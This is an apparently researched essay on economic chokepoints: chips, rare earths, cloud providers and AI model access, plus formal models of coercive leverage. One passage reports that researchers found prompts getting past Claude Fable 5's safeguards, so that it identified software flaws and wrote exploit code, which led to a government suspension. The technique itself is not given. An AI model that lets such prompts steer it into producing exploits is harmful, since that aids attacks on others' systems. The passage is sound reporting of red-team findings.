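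A simplified chip industry might have five designers, one factory and ten cloud companies. The factory makes every chip, so it lies between all 50 pairs of designers and buyers and is a hub in the same sense as SWIFT. ASML supplies the factory's machines, but no chip design passes through ASML on its way to a buyer, so its betweenness in this network is 0. Yet the factory could not expand without ASML and would eventually stop when its machines wore out. Betweenness therefore misses one of the industry's most important chokepoints.

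Rare earths fall between ordinary supply and control of a network hub. A mine is only a supplier, but Chinese refineries have processed ore from California and Myanmar as well as China, so they connect foreign mines with foreign factories. Rare earths also fall outside Farrell and Newman's exception for commodities with many sellers.

Whether an export control counts as weaponized interdependence depends more on what the sender tries to control than on where the supplier is. When China withheld its own magnets in April 2025, it was using bilateral dependence, much as Russia did with gas. Its October rules would have let it restrict sales between a German company and an American one, which is the power over other countries' trade that the 2019 theory describes. The United States made the same shift against Huawei between 2019 and 2020, when it went from stopping American sales to stopping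 Taiwanese ones.

Unlike a bank on SWIFT, a carmaker can switch to another source of magnets by itself, but that source may not exist yet. Fishman writes that a typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to start production, while the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that America could break China's hold on rare earths in two years.

Suppliers also learn less than hubs do, since selling a magnet does not reveal what the buyer does afterwards. But a government can get some of the panopticon effect by making information a condition of supply. Companies applying for Chinese rare-earth licences had to describe their customers and products, and some complained that they were giving away trade secrets. Under the American rule of November 2026, foreign data centres are likewise expected to check who owns their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced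 Computing*, 2026).

China's new controls also fit the theory's second condition, that a state needs institutions able to use its position. When Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute in 2010, Beijing denied imposing an embargo. It passed a national export control law in 2020, and by 2025 it could issue formal rules, require licences, decide which companies received them and suspend the controls as part of a deal.

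Farrell and Newman changed their account accordingly, and in their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, a chokepoint is a technology or material that others need, whether or not it carries their communications. They argue that the United States is now learning what it is like to be treated as it has treated others. They see Washington's June framework deal with China as the turning point, because the United States withdrew threats of its own in order to get supplies moving. They also fear that the Trump administration is weakening the agencies that would have to manage this kind of conflict.

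Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in the council's *Weaponizing Interdependence* that China has weaponized supply, while the United States has weaponized demand by charging other countries for access to its consumers. He thinks it significant that China answered the tariffs through supply chains instead of selling its American government bonds. He also argues that finance is a weaker weapon than people often assume, since Russia kept fighting after the West froze its reserves, and China can fund itself from its own savings.

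Setser's examples mostly concern borrowing and lending. A country that does not need foreign loans may still need to clear payments in dollars, which his evidence about bonds barely addresses. Russia's experience supports him more directly, because it also lost access to much of the dollar payment system and could still sell oil. The comparison with magnets is still uneven, since China withheld them for a few months to win a trade concession, whereas the sanctions on Russia were meant to affect a war that the Russian government considered vital.

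## Cloud services, software and AI models as chokepoints

A cloud provider can cut off a customer by disabling its account. The customer rents computing power, storage or software in the provider's data centre, and the provider's computers check the account at every sign-in. A government that bans chip sales has no such control over chips already sold. Nvidia processors that reached China before the controls of October 2022 kept working afterwards.

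A hospital that buys its servers can keep using them if the supplier's government later bans sales, so it has years to find another supplier before they wear out. If a hospital instead rents servers from a cloud company and the company closes its account, it loses them within minutes, along with any patient records it has not copied elsewhere. The company can do this to one hospital without affecting its other customers, and can reverse it almost as fast.

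Suppliers' control over software varies more. A program on the customer's own computer may keep running without the supplier's consent, though it stops receiving security updates. Much office software now needs a valid online subscription. Most leading AI models work like cloud services. They run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send them requests over the internet. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without asking permission.

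### Three providers under one government

*Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) lists cloud platforms as digital chokepoints, though no single cloud company is as hard to avoid as SWIFT.

Amazon had 28% of the world cloud market in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The three companies' combined share rose from 61% in late 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

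CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives the three companies 67% for the second quarter of 2026, with Amazon down two points from a year earlier and Google up two. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* gives a total of 68% for the last quarter of 2025, when the separate shares add up to 63%. CRN's totals therefore probably cover a narrower part of the market, and the 67% does not show a jump in concentration.

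The US government has jurisdiction over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with each other and together hold nearly two-thirds of the cloud market. A customer in a dispute with one of them can move to another, although a large organization may need months or years to rebuild its systems. Moving among the three does not help a customer whose dispute is with the US government.

The companies have power of their own. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* cites Elon Musk, who could affect the fighting in Ukraine by turning his Starlink satellite internet service on or off in particular areas. It also predicts that governments will press AI companies into serving foreign policy.

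### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions against staff of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The US Treasury put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on its sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

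Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected after it had been in contact with the court. Microsoft did not say whether it closed his account itself or the court did so after discussing the sanctions with it. In either case, Microsoft had a strong reason to want the account closed, because American companies cannot legally provide services to a person under sanctions without permission.

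Other court officials lost consumer services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

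On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences, that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, when the case came before the court, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuing service to Nayara.

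EU sanctions bind companies in the EU, including Microsoft's subsidiaries there, but Microsoft did not publish its legal reasoning. The quick reversal suggests that the law left it some choice and that it had first chosen the cautious reading, as banks do when they stop serving a whole country. The case also suggests that governments other than Washington can use American technology companies as a weapon, since an EU decision was enough to interrupt an Indian company's email.

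The harm was limited. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and kept refining oil. The sanctions also made ships and buyers harder to find, which was probably a bigger problem for a refinery than losing Microsoft's services for eight days.

### Two outages as tests of dependence

No government has yet cut a large modern economy off from the main cloud companies, so the best evidence of what that would do comes from accidents.

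On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon cybersecurity software, which crashed the Windows machines that received it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million devices. Many could not stay running long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

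Those 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but their failure caused widespread disruption because airlines, banks and hospitals were among CrowdStrike's customers. China was largely unaffected because few organizations there used the software.

The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 was shorter and easier to repair. An error in the system that manages internet addresses left one of Amazon's main databases in Northern Virginia without an address, so other programs could not find it. Engineers fixed the address in under three hours, but the failure had spread to other services, so full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks. Companies with no servers in Virginia also had problems, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions depended on that region. The monitoring site Downdetector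 received more than 17 million reports, though one person can file several.

These cases show the harm done in the first hours or days of an outage, but they are much weaker evidence about a deliberate cut-off, in which nobody is trying to restore the service. Most of Amazon's customers waited, because they expected the service to come back and moving would have taken longer than the repair. A customer that Amazon had expelled would have to move, and the damage would depend on whether it had recent copies of its data and staff who could rebuild its systems elsewhere.

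### Europe's response

European governments have tried to make it easier for customers to leave cloud providers, and to buy more themselves from companies outside American jurisdiction. The EU's Data Act, most of which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and bans switching charges from January 2027. It also requires them to guard non-personal data held in the EU against foreign government access that would break European law. The right to switch mainly helps customers who have enough warning to move before they lose access.

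In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for "sovereign" cloud services for EU institutions. The Commission scores bidders on criteria such as ownership, exposure to foreign law and dependence on foreign suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved its civil servants' email from Microsoft to open-source programs, and France announced in January 2026 that its officials would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027.

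The sums are small compared with the market. The tender averages €30 million a year, which Amazon's cloud business takes in about every two to three hours. By Synergy's count, European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% by 2022 and has barely moved since. The Commission's larger plan, announced in February 2025, is a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Just Security puts private investment in AI in the United States at $159 billion in 2025 alone. The gigafactories would probably use Nvidia's chips at first, so they would replace American cloud providers but still depend on an American chip supplier.

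American companies have offered guarantees instead. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services. But in June one of its French executives told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with its own management and staff in the EU. Amazon still owns it, and no court has tested whether the separation would withstand an American order.

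Just Security argues that self-sufficiency is impossible for most countries and recommends agreements among friendly states to guarantee access. Its model is the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed after the 1973 oil crisis to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. Countries cannot store computing time as they store oil, but they could keep spare servers, copies of their data and downloaded AI models, which would also give them time to respond to a cutoff.

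### Renting AI chips through foreign data centres

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth around $100 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer.

American law had left this gap open. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that for nearly 20 years cloud companies had operated on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

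The department then acted without it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the department's rule to 19 November. The rule regulates what a data centre does with its chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another restricted country. The same limit covers companies with a parent based there.

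An H200 provides about 15,800 units of processing power, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. A Malaysian data centre that rents 500 H200s to a Chinese company stays below the limit, at 7.9 million units. If it rents out another 300, the total reaches 12.6 million and it needs American permission, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. The cluster that DeepSeek used for V3 had almost three times the processing power the rule allows, so the rule could stop a Chinese company from renting one of that size.

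Splitting an order for chips across sites may not help, because the rule adds up capacity in linked data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for restricted companies. If a data centre refuses to describe its customers, the government presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. After filing with the department, companies can use an exemption for systems that only recommend products or posts.

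Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The United States cannot switch off the chips of operators that ignore the rule, but it can refuse to sell them more. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the United States may also blacklist companies or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These threats work best on operators that expect to keep buying American chips.

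The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Washington considers these countries unusually likely to pass chips on, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, which may leave Southeast Asia more dependent on providers that Washington can direct.

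Nvidia has added its own restriction and will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The rule is too new to tell how many Chinese developers will lose access.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States used export law to restrict access to an AI model. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

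On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

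The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written after the dispute, traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

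Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could detect the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the suspension kept little from attackers. But most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published its own evidence.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious weaknesses, and computing power for research. DW (2026), citing a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to steps including detecting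 security risks. Although the order named foreign users, the American company that ran the service made the concessions. Anthropic might have made some of these commitments anyway, since it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

The harm was modest for many users because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Companies whose software called Fable automatically were more exposed, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every such connection and check whether foreign staff could reach the model through it. The episode also shows that the provider of a hosted service can cut off selected users only if it knows who they are. SWIFT can identify each bank on its network, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

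The government never enforced the Biden-era control on exports of model weights, and the November 2026 rule repealed it. National Law Review lists the control among the provisions removed with the AI Diffusion Rule. A future suspension may therefore depend on another order to a single company.

### When the developer decides

AI companies also restrict access without a government order. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from its services, wherever they operate, if they are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries.

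A developer can also make a service worse without ending it. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from AI researchers that Anthropic had limited Fable 5 for their kind of work without telling them. Nathan Lambert, who studies openly published models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". A researcher who gets a weaker answer may blame the question and never notice the restriction. Anthropic now says it tells users when Fable's filters block a request and passes the blocked request to an older model.

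Commercial rivalry alone can lead an AI developer to cut off access to its models. Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which bought Cursor, also owns the AI developer xAI. After the purchase, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date, giving Cursor 76 days' notice. In June 2025 Anthropic had given a similar program, Windsurf, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. In both cases programmers could switch to another developer's models, so the cut-off threatened the program's business more than its users' work.

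Openly published models are harder to withdraw, but most people get them from one place. Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest public library of AI models, and on 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to leave the library open. Because Nvidia is also American, the purchase does little to change which government has authority over Hugging Face, but it would let the leading seller of AI chips decide who may use the library and see which models people download. A blocked user would keep the copies they already had but would need another source for new models, and their software that fetches models automatically would be interrupted.

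## How much leverage a chokepoint gives

Whoever controls a chokepoint can demand something in return for leaving it open. Maggiori (2026) uses ASML as an example. The American government wants ASML to stop selling machines to Chinese customers such as SMIC, and threatens to apply the foreign direct product rule if it refuses. Suppose the Chinese sales earn ASML €2 billion a year in profit and the rule would cost it €5 billion. ASML does better to give up the sales, though it would do better to refuse if the sales earned €6 billion.

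The most a sender can extract by threat is what the target would lose by refusing. Maggiori defines the sender's power as this maximum.

### Three conditions for a chokepoint

Fishman argues that many dependencies give little leverage. A market is a true chokepoint only if it meets three conditions:

- One country, or a group of close allies, has a near monopoly.
- Buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term.
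- A cut-off hurts the target much more than the sender.

American tariffs don't rest on a near monopoly, because the United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports. A country shut out of the American market completely could still sell to almost 90% of the world market. In 2025 the tariffs sharply reduced Brazil's and China's sales to the United States, but both countries set records for total exports. By contrast, nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar.

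When judging a chokepoint, it is more useful to ask how long a substitute would take than whether one exists. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and Chinese export curbs emptied American shelves. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint because they could be replaced, but the shortage lasted for months, and China could have made demands during that time.

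Canada shows why the sender's own losses matter. More than 75% of its exports go to the United States, and it cannot quickly redirect its pipelines. But one economist estimated that a 25% tariff on Canadian goods would cost American households about $700 each. The Trump administration exempted most of these goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff on them was only 3.1%.

A sender can sometimes reduce its own losses by changing how it blocks a chokepoint. Iran needed the Strait of Hormuz for its own oil exports, so analysts had assumed it would not close the strait. In 2026 it attacked a few ships with inexpensive drones and missiles instead of laying mines. Tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil stayed away, while those carrying Iranian oil kept sailing.

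### A model of the threat

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out the ceiling mathematically. Their simplest model has one hegemon, meaning a country that can threaten foreign firms, and many other countries. Banks in those countries can use a domestic financial service, the hegemon's service, or both. Events happen in three stages:

1. Each government sets taxes and subsidies that influence which services its banks use.
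2. The hegemon makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. To keep access, the bank must make a payment and change how much it uses each service.
3. Banks that accepted produce with both services, and any that refused have only the domestic one.

A bank accepts the hegemon's terms if its profit with access, V, minus the payment, T, is at least its profit without access, V°. Economists call this condition, V − T ≥ V°, a participation constraint. The hegemon raises T until the two sides are equal, so it collects V − V°. If a bank would earn $100 million with access and $70 million without, the hegemon can demand up to $30 million. In the fuller version of the model, political concessions can replace money.

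The hegemon can increase its power by making its own service better or the alternative worse. Network effects make a domestic service less useful when fewer banks use it, so the hegemon can weaken it by requiring banks to use it less. If a bank earns $100 million with access to the hegemon's service and would now earn only $60 million without it, the hegemon can demand $40 million. Each bank is too small to affect the domestic service much by itself, so it ignores the harm to other banks when it agrees to use the service less.

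The model leaves out retaliation and the sender's own losses, both of which mattered in the conflict over rare earths. In the model, only one country can make threats, so no one can retaliate as China did in 2025. The hegemon also loses nothing by cutting off one tiny bank, so Fishman's condition about the sender's losses has no role.

### A worked example

Fishman's other two conditions, near monopoly and the lack of substitutes, correspond to numbers in the formula for a target's loss. Suppose a service takes a share b of the target's spending, and the hub supplies a share w of that service. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch suppliers. If s is 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price reduces its relative sales by about 3%. The loss from a cut-off is then approximately:

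b/(s − 1) × ln(1/(1 − w))

The formula comes from the higher cost of relying on the remaining suppliers. Losing suppliers with a share w multiplies the effective price of the service by (1/(1 − w)) raised to the power 1/(s − 1). With w at 95% and s at 3, the multiplier is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. If the service takes 5% of spending, the target's total costs rise by 0.05 × ln 4.5, or about 7.5%.

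For b = 5%, the formula gives these losses:

| Hub's share of the service | s = 6 | s = 3 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 85% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 19% |
| 95% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 11.5% | 46% |

These are logarithmic changes, which are close to ordinary percentages when small. The 46% in the last row means costs rise by about 58%.

The full formula that Clayton and colleagues use has more terms. For a single service it is:

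β/(1 − β) × b/(1 − h) × ln(1 − R + R(1 − ω)^((h − 1)/(s − 1)))

R is the share of spending on the service that goes to foreign suppliers, and ω is the hub's share of that foreign part. The elasticity s now applies to switching between foreign suppliers, while h applies to switching between foreign and domestic ones. If h equals s, the exponent is 1 and the expression inside the logarithm becomes 1 − Rω. Since Rω equals w, the hub's share of the whole supply, the formula reduces to the simpler one multiplied by β/(1 − β).

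That multiplier converts higher costs into lost profit. Clayton and colleagues set β at 0.8, so a firm spends 80 cents of each dollar of revenue on inputs and keeps 20 as profit. A 1% rise in input costs takes 0.8 cents from those 20, or 4% of profit. The 7.5% rise in costs therefore reduces profit by 30% in log terms, or about 26%.

### Why the last points of market share matter most

The loss depends on how much supply remains outside the hub. With s at 3, the loss grows by 1.7 points each time the outside supply halves, so a hub gains as much leverage by going from 50% to 75% of the market as by going from 98% to 99%. A hub that falls from 99% to 95% loses about a third of its leverage.

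The alternative supplier gains less leverage than the hub loses. If the hub supplies 90% and a rival 10%, losing the hub would cost the target 5.8%, while losing the rival would cost only 0.3%. A small or medium-sized country can therefore use a second supplier to resist pressure without becoming dependent on that supplier.

Clayton and colleagues apply this to Russia, which prepared for sanctions after 2014. They estimate that the share of Russia's imported financial services supplied by the United States and its allies fell from about 93% to about 84%, and that their financial power over Russia roughly halved. The lower share alone would have cut that power by only about a third. Most of the rest of the decline comes from Russia spending less on foreign finance. The data are poor, and one of the paper's four series shows almost no lasting decline in the allies' share.

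Leverage is greatest soon after a cut-off, because s is lower when buyers have had little time to adjust. At a 95% share, lowering s from 3 to 1.5 raises the loss from 7.5% to 30%. As s approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, even if the hub has a small share. Clayton and colleagues estimate medium-run losses, assuming that firms can fully rearrange their purchases but countries can't build new financial systems.

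The formula also assumes that firms can make do with less of a service when it becomes expensive. This assumption fits banking better than car parts. Suppose a car that costs $20,000 to build contains $30 of basic chips, and one supplier provides 95% of them. With s at 3, the formula gives a loss of about 0.2%, or $45 a car. But when Nexperia's chips ran short in 2025, Honda cut production because it could not finish a car without them. So the formula greatly understates the short-run leverage that comes from controlling a cheap but essential part.

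### Estimates for real countries

Clayton and colleagues estimate the power of the United States and China over other countries from 2019 trade data. They calculate American power twice, once for the United States alone and once for a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. Only the coalition could cut a country off from SWIFT as well as from American banks. The table gives the estimated loss of profits, again as logarithmic percentages:

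| Target | Finance, United States alone | Finance, American coalition | Finance, China | Goods and other services, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 4.6 | 26.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Singapore | 2.1 | 13.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Mexico | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Turkey | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Russia | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Vietnam | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| India | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
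| China | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | – |

These losses are percentages of profits, not of GDP. Under the model's assumptions, profits are roughly a fifth of national income, so the 26.6% for the Emirates is about 5% of income.

Allies greatly increase US leverage. In the average country, finance takes 5% of spending, and 17% of that goes to foreign suppliers. The United States alone supplies 22% of the foreign part, and the coalition of the United States and its allies supplies 78%. Putting these averages into the full formula gives a loss of about 1.1% of profits for the United States alone and 7.2% for the coalition. The coalition therefore has about 6.5 times as much power as the United States alone, with only about 3.5 times the market share.

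The low figure for China reflects how much finance Chinese banks already provide at home. But the data combine payments with insurance and asset management, and domestic insurance cannot replace dollar clearing for a Chinese exporter that earns dollars. Clayton and colleagues suspect that combining these services understates how concentrated international payments are.

The results also depend heavily on the elasticity for finance, which the paper sets at 1.78 based on a 2017 study. It calculates that American financial power would fall quickly if the elasticity were 3 or more. The estimates are better for comparing countries than for predicting what a particular cut-off would cost.

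### Measuring both sides' losses

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) measures how much a trade cut-off would hurt each side. It uses a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries. For each of the 3,160 pairs of countries, it simulates an end to trade in both directions and calculates how much economic activity each country would lose. In the simulation, firms look for replacements among their existing partners, but prices stay fixed and some of the lost trade never recovers.

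In a break between the median pair of countries, one would lose more than four times as large a share of its activity as the other. About one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its relationships, and China in all but one. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less in either case. Most of the imbalance comes from differences in economic size, since the same lost dollars are a smaller share of a larger economy. Trade deficits explain almost none of it.

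The two papers measure different things, relative vulnerability and the size of the loss. A large difference in vulnerability makes a threat more believable, but the size of the loss limits what the threat can extract. If one country would lose 0.4% of its activity and the other 0.1%, the first is four times as vulnerable, but a threat still cannot extract concessions from it worth more than that 0.4%.

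Their estimates also differ in size. Bhattathiripad and Veetil find that Vietnam would lose a tenth of its economic activity in a break with China. Clayton and colleagues put China's power over Vietnam at 6.8% of profits, or about 1.4% of income. The first figure covers the short run and includes lost exports, while the second counts only lost supplies, after firms have had time to adjust. The first kind of estimate is more relevant to a sender that needs a concession within weeks.

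Neither approach captures the magnet shortage of 2025. Bhattathiripad and Veetil rate the United States as stronger than China, but the United States made concessions to get rare earths. Fifty industries are too few to separate dysprosium from other metals. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their broad categories could hide China's control of such materials.

### Why a successful threat leaves little evidence

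In the model, every bank accepts the hegemon's offer, so the hegemon never cuts anyone off. The penalty affects a bank's decision only because the bank would face it if it refused. When a sender carries out a threat meant to win a concession, the target has already refused the demand or doubted that the threat was serious.

The sanctions on Iran involved one threat that worked and one that failed. In 2012 SWIFT gave in while Congress was still considering penalties, so the United States never had to punish it. Iran had refused to change its nuclear programme, so the United States carried out its threat. A list of sanctions would include Iran but omit SWIFT, so the success rate of imposed sanctions understates the leverage of chokepoints.

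Sanctions also have a poor record because hostile governments use them when success is unlikely. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this argument to a 1999 model by Drezner. Some sanctions come with no demand. Fishman distinguishes coercion from measures that only express disapproval or weaken a rival, such as the 2022 chip controls, which China could not have ended by agreeing to a particular request.

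Threats also fail when a target values what it would have to give up more than it fears the penalty. The Biden administration warned Russia of severe consequences before the 2022 invasion, and Russia invaded anyway. Clayton and colleagues estimate the coalition's total power over Russia at 7.9% of profits, or about 1.6% of national income. The estimate leaves out frozen reserves and lost export sales, but even a much larger loss might not have prevented the invasion.

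Firms are often easier to coerce than governments. A bank with little business in a sanctioned country loses little by leaving, but the sanctioning state may value the bank's departure much more highly because it isolates the country. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines this difference. A state that threatens a government instead of a firm loses some of this advantage, but the threatened government may be able to direct domestic firms that the sanctioning state cannot reach.

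The sender must also be willing to bear the cost of carrying out the threat. Fishman thinks America's main weakness is its low tolerance for economic pain. After Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the Trump administration lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to hold down prices, even though it was at war with Iran. Other governments therefore have reason to doubt that the United States would carry out a threat if doing so would make fuel more expensive.

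### Threatening several networks at once

A sender can often extract more by threatening to close several networks at once. Suppose two suppliers each provide 45% of a service, with b at 5% and s at 3. Losing one would cost the target 1.5%, because the other is still available. Losing both would cost 5.8%, almost twice the sum of the separate losses. This is why the American coalition has so much more financial power than the United States alone.

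The gain is smaller when a user needs both networks for the same task. If a bank needs both messaging and clearing to make a payment, losing either one stops the payment, and losing the other as well adds little harm.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) identifies another advantage that comes from contracts courts cannot fully enforce. Suppose a manufacturer could gain $10 million by taking a shipment without paying, but would lose its relationship with the supplier, which is worth only $6 million to it. The supplier therefore refuses to ship on credit. The manufacturer also owes a bank $8 million, and defaulting would end a banking relationship worth $20 million to it.

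If a hegemon can make both partners drop the manufacturer for cheating either one, the manufacturer would gain $18 million by cheating both and lose $26 million. It now has a reason to pay, so the supplier can safely ship. The threat has made a profitable trade possible, and the hegemon can demand part of the profit. Maggiori, in a summary of *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, adds that the retaliation may come through third parties who are themselves under pressure. For example, a foreign bank may drop an Iranian customer to protect its dollar accounts.

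### Why compliance has to end the pressure

A target gains nothing by complying if it expects to be cut off anyway. Suppose a cut-off would cost the target 7.5%, and it puts the chance of a cut-off at 90% if it refuses and 10% if it complies. Complying lowers the chance by 80 percentage points, so the target will give up at most 0.8 × 7.5%, or 6%. If it thinks the chance would still be 60% after it complied, it will give up at most 2.25%. A sender can therefore lose leverage by breaking promises as well as by making empty threats.

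The United States lifted its ban on ZTE once the company had met its terms, but it reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Senders of sanctions without a track record, which could include AI systems, would have to find some other way to convince targets that complying will bring relief.

The target also has to be able to do what the sender wants. In September 2026 Trump threatened to stop trade with every country that sells more to the United States than it buys, unless the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. Krugman found it odd to direct the demand at the Federal Reserve. The countries facing the embargo could not set American interest rates, so they could not avoid it by complying.

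Even a hegemon that keeps its word can make another demand later, because it still controls the hub. Suppose a country would earn 100 with access to a network and 60 without it, so the hegemon can take up to 40. A government that expects this could build up its domestic service in advance, leave the network and earn 70, and the hegemon would get nothing. If the hegemon could bind itself to take no more than 15, the country would stay and keep 85, and both would be better off.

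Clayton and colleagues show that, in their simplest model, such a commitment increases both the hegemon's power and other countries' welfare. They interpret international organizations partly as rules that a powerful state accepts because other countries are then more willing to depend on it. The argument holds only if the hegemon cannot easily abandon the rules once others have joined.

American promises of restraint have had little effect so far. Fishman writes that every president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor, although officials of both parties have warned against overuse. He proposes that Congress bar sanctions on more sectors unless it approves them itself. Laws already limit the president's power to sanction food, medicine and informational materials.

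## Why chokepoints fail or wear out

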